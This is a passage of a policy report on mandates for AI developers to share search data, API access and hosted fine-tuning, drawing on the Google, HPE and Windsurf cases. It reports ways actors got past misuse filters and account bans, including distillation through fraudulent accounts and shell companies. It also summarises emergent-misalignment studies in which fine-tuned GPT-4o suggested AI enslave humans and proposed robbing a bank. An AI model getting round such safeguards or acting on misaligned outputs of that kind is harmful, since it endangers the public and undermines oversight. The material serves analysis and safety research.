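| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |

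The most important change is to the test for queries. Under the new rule, the boiler question stays in the shared data if enough people have used each of its words, even if nobody else has combined them. Rivals also learn how people rephrase a failed search, because the order requires linking up to three related queries from the same user.

Google argued that the Commission's approach was unsafe, and told journalists that its staff had needed less than two hours to link queries in the proposed format to named people. The Commission answered that Google had picked worst cases and had tested the format without the security controls that recipients must have. After that test, it also raised one threshold from 50 users to 1,000. The Commission's own experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. For queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000, they succeeded as little as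 10% of the time. For very similar queries in a group of 5,000, they succeeded about 50% of the time. The experts' report had given this second rate as 20%, a mistake that Google spotted.

The European Commission accepts that altering the data leaves some risk and relies on contracts to address it. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, delete it after 13 months, and never try to identify users. *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), the Commission's summary of the search decision, adds that an independent auditor must approve each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.) These rules are a reasonable way to protect data held by a few audited companies, but they would not work for a public release.

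Google wanted to exclude AI chatbots, arguing that they are assistants, not search engines. According to PPC Land, the Commission looked at how they work. A chatbot that answers questions about current events uses a language model to write the text and a separate component to crawl, index and rank web pages, much as any search engine does. A chatbot with search can therefore qualify if its search service has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. The company must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is newer than that, have raised more than €50 million.

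The European Commission lets a chatbot company use Google's data only to improve its search component, and forbids recipients to train general-purpose AI models on it. Google does not have to share its algorithms. The US judgment is looser about how recipients use the data. It lets them improve a competing AI product and does not single out model training. The Commission left the treatment of data from Gemini, Google's own assistant, to later talks.

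The price of the data covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending it, plus a return no higher than Alphabet's cost of capital. Google can add a margin if the buyer is the size of a gatekeeper, or if Google proves that its own use of the data can't cover the cost of collecting it. Google has until January 2027 to set final prices, so nobody yet knows whether more companies will buy this dataset than bought the last one.

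### Android features for rival assistants

On the same day, the Commission adopted a decision on Android, Google's operating system for phones. Gemini could respond to a spoken wake word, read what was on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while assistants that users had installed mostly could not. The Commission's summary of the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals free of charge. Google must open most of them by August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

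One of the 11 features is Gemini Nano, a small AI model that comes with many Android phones and runs on the phone itself. Other developers could already use it, and the decision guarantees that it will work as well for them as for Google's own services. This resembles API access, except that the weights are on the phone. The Commission describes a right to call the model but doesn't mention a right to copy or alter it. Rivals can also install their own models and run them on the same terms as Google's.

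Google may restrict five sensitive features, including automating tasks in other apps, to companies that meet privacy and security standards. Both Google and independent bodies will certify applicants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this for giving Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. An AI developer required to vet its own competitors would have the same conflict of interest. The American judgment handles this better because the government certifies recipients.

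### Two cases about code

Courts have considered making firms share source code, with different results. When Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought its rival Juniper Networks, the US government sued and then settled. HPE agreed to sell one of its businesses and to license the source code of AI Ops for Mist, software that uses machine learning to manage office wireless networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) approved the settlement in August.

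This is closer to an order to share AI technology than anything in the Google cases, but it is a limited precedent. HPE agreed to the terms, and the court decided only that the settlement served the public interest, partly because the government might have lost at trial. The settlement describes the asset as source code, which does not by itself show whether trained models are included. Critics, including the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that called the licence "a time-limited starting kit", also doubted how much it would achieve.

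The parties later amended the settlement to let the licensee ask for reasonable extensions and to remove the limit on how many Juniper employees it may try to recruit. Removing that limit may be worth as much as the code, because much of what staff know isn't written down. An order to share an AI developer's training code could similarly bar the developer from using its contracts to stop staff from joining the recipient.

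In the other case, over Google's advertising technology, the US Department of Justice asked a court in Virginia to make Google publish the code that picks the final winner when a website auctions advertising space. The department argued that competition would not recover without this step and the sale of Google's ad exchange. Google offered instead to give website publishers data about how the auction reached its results. The judge rejected the department's proposals in September 2026 (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026). Her reasons were under seal at the time, so the order alone is weak evidence of how courts view forced publication of code.

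### When the law can compel a firm to deal

Under American law, a company can generally choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to use antitrust law to make a telephone company give rivals better access to its network. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski areas had sold a joint pass with a smaller rival for years. It then stopped and refused to sell the rival tickets even at full price, which looked like giving up profit to destroy a competitor. The Supreme Court has since described the case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

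Under these rules, a lawsuit is unlikely to force a developer to share weights it has never licensed. A case would be closer to *Aspen Skiing* if a developer sold API access and then cut off one customer for competing with it. The customer would still have to show that the refusal made no business sense except as a way to harm competition.

Courts have much more freedom to order sharing once they have found some other violation. Google lost the search case because of its exclusive contracts, not for refusing to share data, and the court ordered sharing as part of the remedy. The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that a remedy at that stage should free the market, take away the gains from the violation and prevent a repetition, with doubts resolved against the violator. A court still can't simply order whatever would produce the most competition. The court also cited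 a warning from *Trinko* that judges should not impose a duty to deal that they can't explain or supervise.

European courts are more willing to compel a dominant company to deal with a rival, but only under strict conditions. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court held that a refusal is unlawful if access is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, and there is no objective justification. When the dominant company would have to license intellectual property, the courts have also asked whether its refusal blocks a new product that customers want. The 2007 Microsoft judgment relaxed this condition, accepting that a refusal could also do harm by holding back technical development.

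A claimant seeking access to model weights would find it hardest to prove that they are indispensable. The developer could point to open-weight models and to rivals that trained their own. The claimant would have to show that none of these was a realistic substitute, which might be possible if one model were far ahead of the rest.

API access is easier to order than the release of weights. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's highest court held that a company that built its platform for others to use can be required to give access even if that access is not indispensable. A commercial API seems to count as a platform built for others to use, while weights that a developer has always kept private do not. European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the Commission ordered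 Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants while it investigates.

A legislature can avoid these tests by writing the duty into law. Under the DMA, the Commission did not have to prove that Google's search data was indispensable, because Article 6(11) already required Google to share it. But the Act applies only to listed services, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The list adopted in 2022 doesn't include AI models as such, so a duty to share weights would probably need new legislation.

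### What carries over to AI models

An AI mandate could copy many of the terms in the Google orders. Vetted recipients, licences that limit use, audits and an end date would all suit the sharing of a training dataset, records of how people use a model, or API access. A regulator that wanted rivals to build their own models could also adapt the declining cap on syndication, by giving them cheap API access for a few years and reducing it on a published schedule.

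These controls would protect weights less well. Even if a court licensed them only to a few audited rivals, the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Leaked weights would keep working, whereas search data loses much of its commercial value as it ages, and Google can stop sending new batches to a recipient that breaks the rules.

The pricing rules also fit weights badly. Google collects search data while running a profitable service, so it can share the data at cost and still recover what it spent. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, so the same formula would give a price near zero, and the recipients would then compete for the revenue meant to pay for training. A mandate for weights would need either a price that contributes to the cost of training or a delay long enough for the developer to earn back that cost first.

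The Microsoft precedent supports orders to share interface information more than orders to share weights. Microsoft's rivals already had server software and only needed the interface information to make that software work with Windows. A company with its own AI model may similarly need access to a phone's features or an office program's files, and the Android decision follows that pattern. But a company that wants a dominant developer's weights usually wants the model's abilities, which no interface specification contains, so ordering the developer to hand over the weights would be closer to ordering Microsoft to give away Windows.

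The American reasoning about the gains from a violation could extend to model weights. Suppose a developer used unlawful exclusive contracts to get data that nobody else could buy, and trained its model on it. The weights would contain some of the benefit, so a government could argue that sharing the data alone came too late. The developer would reply that the weights also reflect years of lawful research and spending, which nobody can separate out. In the search case, the court gave rivals the data and let Google keep its models, and a future court would find that choice easier to defend than ordering the weights shared.

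Weights would be easier to police than data in one respect, because a company that receives them can run them and compare the answers with those of the developer's commercial service. It would quickly notice if the developer had sent a weaker model, provided the order specified which version it was owed. Google's first European dataset, by contrast, nominally complied for two years while leaving out most of what rivals needed, and the Commission had to examine samples of the original data to judge the alternatives.

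## Access to the running model through an API

An order to sell access to a running model requires less of a dominant developer than any other openness mandate, because only the model's answers leave the developer's servers. The leading developers already sell this access, so the order would mostly determine which customers they must serve and on what terms.

### What the customer gets

API customers usually pay by the token, both for the prompts and documents their software sends and for the text, code or images it gets back. They can choose among the available versions of the model and adjust a few settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and how much the wording varies between attempts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model.

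API customers never get the model's weights and may not see everything it writes. Anthropic's Claude models reason in text before answering hard problems, but customers receive only a summary of this reasoning. Anthropic explained in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that these summaries make saved conversations less useful for training another model.

An API supplier can raise its price, slow its responses, change its terms or retire a version of the model. A company that holds the weights can keep running an old version, but an API customer has to switch when the supplier retires it, and prompts tuned to one version may work badly on the next. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how software accessed GPT-3.5. It also cites research that closed models have about 80% of usage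 and 96% of revenue even though open models are often cheaper, which it attributes to lock-in. Some customers, though, probably choose closed models because they are better.

### Windsurf and Cursor

A supplier can also stop serving a customer altogether. The startup Windsurf made a coding agent, software that writes and edits programs on request. The agent's default model was a version of Claude that Windsurf had adapted. By April 2025 the company was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and in early May news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion.

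Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the startup's access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. Some frustrated users left for competing products, as Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan recount in *AI Neutrality*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

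Both reasons are plausible. A company short of computing power has to ration it, and few would choose to supply their main rival. But Anthropic also sold its own coding agent, Claude Code, so it stood to gain if Windsurf's customers left, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced its decision. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Google hired its leaders, Cognition bought the rest, and by November 2025 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude.

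In January 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by xAI, which develops the Grok models. xAI was using Claude through Cursor, the largest independent coding agent, so this time Anthropic had blocked a customer of its customer. Ramzanali and Rajan report no explanation from Anthropic. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Ramzanali and Wheeler expect that Cursor and xAI would then have reason to favour each other.

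Two disputes involving one developer show that a supplier can cut off a successful customer within days, but not that the practice is common. Ramzanali and Rajan found no American law that clearly forbids it.

### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a sample statute, modelled on the rules for American telephone companies, that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers". The ban would cover prices, access, speed, rate limits, reliability and the model versions each customer can use. A provider could still charge more for faster service if it offered that tier on the open market, but it could not give a better deal to companies it owns, invests in or partners with.

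The statute would also bar a provider from giving its affiliates first claim on scarce computing power, or charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once. The provider could not use an application's private business information to compete with that application, or bundle access to a model with a product that isn't necessary for the model to work. It would have to publish its prices, its policies on quality of service and its grounds for denying service.

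Although the proposal targets gatekeepers, its statute has no size threshold. It applies to anyone who offers a "foundation model", which it defines so broadly that the maker of a spam filter might qualify. A legislature could fix this by setting a minimum API revenue. It would also have to choose an enforcer, since Ramzanali and Rajan do not specify one. They prefer an act of Congress to a Federal Trade Commission rule, which would face litigation, and to antitrust suits, which would target one developer at a time. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

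The statute lets a provider refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls and companies on American sanctions or national security lists. It also protects a provider that is complying with a law or court order. Ramzanali and Rajan also wanted to let a provider refuse customers over fraud and security threats, but their wording says that nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a provider from guarding against misuse but doesn't let it refuse a customer for that reason.

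The phrase "similarly situated" will cause more trouble, because the statute doesn't define it. The Windsurf case inspired Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, and they believe the rule would have protected the company. But Anthropic could have replied that a company about to join its main rival was in a different situation from an independent startup. If a court accepted that argument, the rule would not have protected Windsurf.

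### How a supplier can remove a customer's margin

A developer can ruin a competing customer without cutting off its access. Suppose a startup sells a coding tool to 10,000 programmers for $50 a month each. Each programmer uses 10 million tokens a month, and the developer charges the startup $3 per million. The startup also spends $150,000 a month on staff and other costs, however many subscribers it has. The developer sells a similar tool to another 10,000 programmers and has the same staff costs, but running the model costs it only $1 per million tokens. The table shows both companies' monthly results.

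| | Startup at $50 | Startup at $40 | Startup at $50 with slower service | Developer's own tool at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Revenue | $500,000 | $400,000 | $375,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of tokens | $300,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff and other costs | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Profit or loss | $50,000 | −$50,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

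The startup makes a profit of $50,000 a month until the developer cuts the price of its own tool to $40. The developer still makes $150,000 a month, but the startup loses $50,000 if it matches the cut, even though the API price hasn't changed. Alternatively, the developer could leave its prices alone and answer the startup's requests more slowly than those from its own tool. If a quarter of the startup's subscribers leave because of the delays, its profit disappears.

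A neutrality rule would address the slower service fairly directly, because the developer would have to offer the startup the same speed on the same terms. It would also cover a favourable price for an affiliate. If the developer had invested in another coding startup of the same size and charged it $2 per million tokens, that company would save $100,000 a month, and the developer would need a good reason for the lower price.

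A price cut on the developer's own tool is harder to police because the tool has no API bill. The sample statute covers customers "owned or operated by" the provider, which may not include a team inside the company. Even if the law made that team pay $3 per million tokens, the money would only move from one part of the developer to another. For the same reason, a high API price that applied equally to everyone would hurt only independent customers.

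Telephone regulators have dealt with this problem by asking whether the supplier's own product would break even if the supplier had to pay the price it charges outside customers. At $40, the developer's tool would lose $50,000 a month and fail the test. The developer could pass by cutting the API price to $2.50 per million tokens. It would then earn $150,000 a month from serving the startup, the same amount it earns from its own tool. But it could also pass by raising the price of its tool to $45, and programmers would then pay more than they would without the rule.

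The rule would not create a new frontier developer. In its best month the startup makes $50,000, and at that rate it would need more than 160 years to save $100 million, less than a leading model now costs to train. It would have no weights to start from and would still pay the developer $3.6 million a year for tokens. The rule might help it survive long enough to learn what programmers want and adapt someone else's open-weight model. That would add useful competition among coding tools, but the supply of frontier models would stay as concentrated as before. Unlike Google's duty to syndicate its search results, the sample statute also has no end date, so nothing in it pushes customers to build their own models.

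### The case against intervening

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that regulators are trying to prevent harm they can't yet identify. The paper is mainly about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and doesn't discuss the neutrality proposal, but much of its argument applies to that proposal.

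Barnett regards supply deals between large technology companies and model developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the large companies provide money and computing power and the developers provide expertise. Without Microsoft's investment, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup. The deals also leave developers fairly free to work with other companies. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in January 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October. OpenAI has also licensed its chatbot service to Apple.

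Leading companies in digital markets can lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did when smartphones arrived. *AI Neutrality* cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that support Barnett's point. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% by 2025, when Anthropic had 40%.

Barnett also draws on an older argument in antitrust economics that a monopolist gains nothing by taking over its customers' market, because it can already collect all the available profit through the price of what it sells. In the coding example, the developer could take the startup's entire profit by charging it $3.50 per million tokens, without building a tool. If the developer builds one anyway, it probably does so because it can make something better or cheaper.

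Barnett accepts an exception where a company shuts out competitors that are at least as efficient, and gives Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser as an example. That exception may cover coding agents. Netscape threatened Microsoft partly because programs might have come to depend on the browser instead of Windows. Windsurf lets its users choose among more than 20 models, which makes them less dependent on any one model. A model developer might give up some API revenue to prevent that.

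Ramzanali and Rajan also reply that a market can change leaders often and still treat customers badly, which they call a "serial monopoly". Each leader has power for only a few months, but a startup that loses access to the best model in that time may not last until the next leader appears. Windsurf's experience partly supports both sides. It had other models to offer and it survived, but it lost customers when it lost access to Claude.

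Barnett cites reports that OpenAI sold its most advanced models for businesses at much lower prices than Microsoft charged for competing products. Barnett takes this as evidence that Microsoft had not gained exclusive control of OpenAI's technology. The reports also describe a supplier undercutting its own customer, though Microsoft can withstand that better than a startup can.

The case for a neutrality rule depends on how easily customers can switch models. When several models are about equally good, competition between their developers already protects most customers, and a rule would add legal costs for little benefit. The rule would help most when one model is well ahead at a particular task and its developer sells a product for the same task.

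### What the developer can still see and stop

Under any API mandate, the developer would keep its filters, its monitoring and its ability to close accounts. The cases of misuse that Anthropic says its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 give some idea of what these controls achieve.

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many conversations together. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were really Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, but Anthropic's investigators connected the accounts and banned them. If the studio had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would have seen the pattern.

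In other cases Anthropic acted only after the damage was done. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The wider group also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make the virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.

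Another researcher, working on bird flu, used only Anthropic's weakest class of models because the filters on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical.

Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they can't show how many others it misses. They suggest that closing an account only delays a determined user, and that strong filters on the best models achieve more.

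A duty to serve could weaken these controls. Anthropic often acts on circumstantial evidence, such as a proxy server, a throwaway email address or a connection to a military institute. A customer it turned away could sue, and Anthropic might have to explain its suspicions in court and so reveal how it detects misuse. The duty to publish grounds for denying service could also reveal its methods if the policy were too detailed.

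Equal terms could also weaken safeguards against misuse. The platform in the chikungunya case hid its users' requests with a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider keeps no record of conversations. If a developer offered that service to a hospital, a reseller could demand it too. Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which treat customers differently according to who they are.

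A better statute would explicitly let developers treat customers differently based on verified identity, security record and willingness to accept monitoring. It could let a developer suspend an account immediately and justify the decision afterwards to an independent reviewer, who could see the evidence in confidence. A quick review would help protect a startup in Windsurf's position if a developer used a security concern as a pretext for cutting off a competitor.

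### Distillation

Developers copy a model's capabilities through an API mainly by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. They can also use the stronger model to write practice problems for their own model or grade its work. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told American senators that distillation lets developers speed up or skip some stages of building a model but doesn't let them steal a whole model (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

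Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic named more companies and gave much larger numbers in its September report.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
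| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

In between, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September figure probably includes some of these exchanges.

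Google has also described frequent attempts to copy its Gemini models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. In September, U.S. government agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

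These numbers measure traffic, which is a poor guide to what the companies learned. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers, and were also saving conversations for training. Z.AI used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. In April, before Anthropic published the largest figures, Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

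Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended the accused companies in comments quoted by the state-run Global Times. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to preserve a monopoly (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Tian is right about distillation, and the American companies agree. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics often distil commercial models with little objection. The Deep View reported that OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids customers from using its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models".

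A competition authority should treat the developers' two objections differently. Opening accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Training a competing model on paid-for answers breaks a term that the developer wrote to protect itself from competition. Toner describes this as a breach of contract, and adds that recreating a rival's training data might also count as taking its trade secrets.

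There is also a safety objection, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model that someone else trains on Claude's answers. Anthropic reports from its own research, without giving figures, that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning ability. If the company that trained the model then publishes its weights, as Moonshot and Z.AI have done with their own models, anyone can use it and nobody can withdraw it.

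Filters can limit what others copy from a model through its API. Z.AI's researchers tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Ruberry reports that by late September Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at hacking. It is unclear how much of that skill came from distillation, but one developer's strong filters evidently don't stop a company from learning from another developer's models.

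The neutrality statute would let a developer refuse Chinese companies, but the developer would have to recognise them first. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, and SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors. Stricter identity checks would catch more of these cases, but Toner warns that they would also flag legitimate customers. Disputes could also arise over the summaries that Anthropic provides in place of Claude's full reasoning, because if a developer's own coding tool could read the full text, its competitors might call the difference discrimination.

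A ban on training competing models would probably be allowed under a neutrality rule, because it applies to every customer alike. A regulator that wanted API access to help create new model developers would have to remove that ban, at least for approved companies. An identified rival with a contract would be easier to supervise than thousands of fake accounts, and the regulator could require the rival to test its model and add its own safeguards before release. The American court in the Google search case was more cautious and accepted such a ban for syndicated results.

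## Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

A mandate could go beyond API access and require the developer to train a version of its model for any customer that asks. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data and gets a model suited to its own work, while the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights.

### From a file of examples to a tuned model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort letters into its own 40 categories of claim. Its staff upload a file of examples, each pairing a letter with the right category. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The insurer chooses a few settings, such as how many times the training software goes through the file, and starts the job. The software compares the model's category for each letter with the insurer's and adjusts weights to bring the two closer. The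 insurer then gets an address for sending new letters to the tuned model, but no file of weights.

Google's service trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with the original model. If the developer adjusted every weight in the model instead, it would have to store and run a separate copy of an enormous model for each customer. In the most common method of training an adapter, the original weights stay fixed and the software learns a correction to some of the large tables of numbers that make up the model. If W is one of these tables, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables multiplied together. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If B is 32 columns wide and A is 32 rows high, together they contain about 524,000, less than 1% as many. The developer can therefore keep one copy of the original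 model on its chips and apply each customer's adapter when that customer sends a request.

Some tasks have many good answers, so a customer may find it easier to score answers than to write them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads questions and a scoring program. The model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Google Cloud, this can work with as few as several dozen questions.

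### What developers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January 2027.

Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models. It offers reinforcement fine-tuning to customers generally for o4-mini, a small model from April 2025, but only by invitation for GPT-5, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. OpenAI is retiring the same version of GPT-5 from its own API in December 2026. Google offers the method for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from its cheaper lines, and charges 1.5 times the normal price to run the fine-tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

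Amazon has offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. When this option launched, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models as available for tuning, but the only Claude model listed is still Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

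These offers mostly cover small or old models. A rule that gave rivals the same fine-tuning service as other customers would therefore achieve little, and nothing if the developer closed the service to everyone. A more useful order would require the developer to offer fine-tuning on every model it sells through its API, for as long as it sells that model. But the developer might then have to maintain a service that few customers want, because newer models follow written instructions better and many customers may no longer need tuning.

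### What a competitor gains

The main benefit of fine-tuning is better performance on a narrow task. In a Microsoft tutorial on summarising medical articles, Bolli (2026) reported that tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95%. Prompts shrank from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400 because the tuned model needed fewer instructions, and running costs fell to 50–70% of their previous level. These are a vendor's rounded figures for a task it chose, so they illustrate a good case rather than a typical one.

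Tuning can also raise running costs if the host charges more for tuned models. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens, tuning cuts the instructions in each request from 1,000 tokens to 300, and the host charges 1.5 times the normal price for the tuned model. If the customer's document and the model's answer add 500 tokens to each request, 1,000 requests cost $4.50 without tuning and $3.60 with it. If the document and answer add 3,000 tokens, the cost rises from $12 to $14.85. The customer breaks even when they add 1,100 tokens, before paying for the training. If a mandate let the developer set this surcharge, the surcharge could remove much of the saving.

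Hosted fine-tuning also lets a company benefit from private data that the developer never had. For example, an insurer's records of thousands of past decisions may reflect judgements that its staff couldn't easily write down as instructions. An application maker that has collected such data can offer something the developer's general model can't, which gives it some protection if the developer launches a competing product.

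Hosting companies gain nothing from this option because they still have no weights to run. A company training its own frontier model gains little more than it would from an API.

### Dependence on the host

A customer can't take its tuned model elsewhere. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* promises customers exclusive use of a model they tune on the company's pay-per-token service. They can delete the model but can't download it. The adapter alone wouldn't help, because it consists of corrections to the weights of one particular model.

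The customer keeps its examples and scoring programs and can use them to tune another model, but it has to pay for training again and repeat its tests. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of experience with one model family as a source of lock-in. According to *AI Neutrality*, the startup Windsurf lost access to a Claude model it had tuned when Anthropic cut it off.

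A developer can cause the same loss by retiring an old model. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the money spent on tuning would go to waste. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's forum, the operator of a commercial service built on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked whether the service would stop working in October 2026 and whether Google planned to support tuning on a newer Pro model. A mandate could reduce this risk by setting a minimum life for tuned models, though the developer would then have to keep chips available for old models that few people use.

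The host also needs to process the customer's training data, which may include the customer's most valuable information. For instance, a legal startup's examples could show a developer with its own legal product which tasks lawyers pay for and what they consider a good answer. Microsoft promises not to use uploaded training data to improve its own or anyone else's models, except as the customer directs. A customer that competes with the host may want more than a promise, such as outside audits or a neutrality rule that covers training data.

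### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Research has found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. There is also evidence that it can make a model behave badly when the customer does not intend it to.

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers could train it only through a hosted service. Jan Betley and colleagues trained it on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the paper's publisher. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including some that suggested AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

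Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. But Betley's team did not see the effect in models trained on secure code, so practice at coding doesn't explain the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside coding (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained versions of GPT-4o on the answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly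 wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect was much weaker with data written by people, which is reassuring for customers whose files contain some mistakes.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, collecting more than a million responses. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Developers rarely publish the size of their best commercial models, but many of them are probably large enough to be at risk.

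They also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, so they made each adjustment to the weights smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. A host controls the training, so for every customer it could save copies of the model along the way, test them and keep the last one that wasn't misaligned. Nobody could force a company that fine-tunes downloaded weights to do the same.

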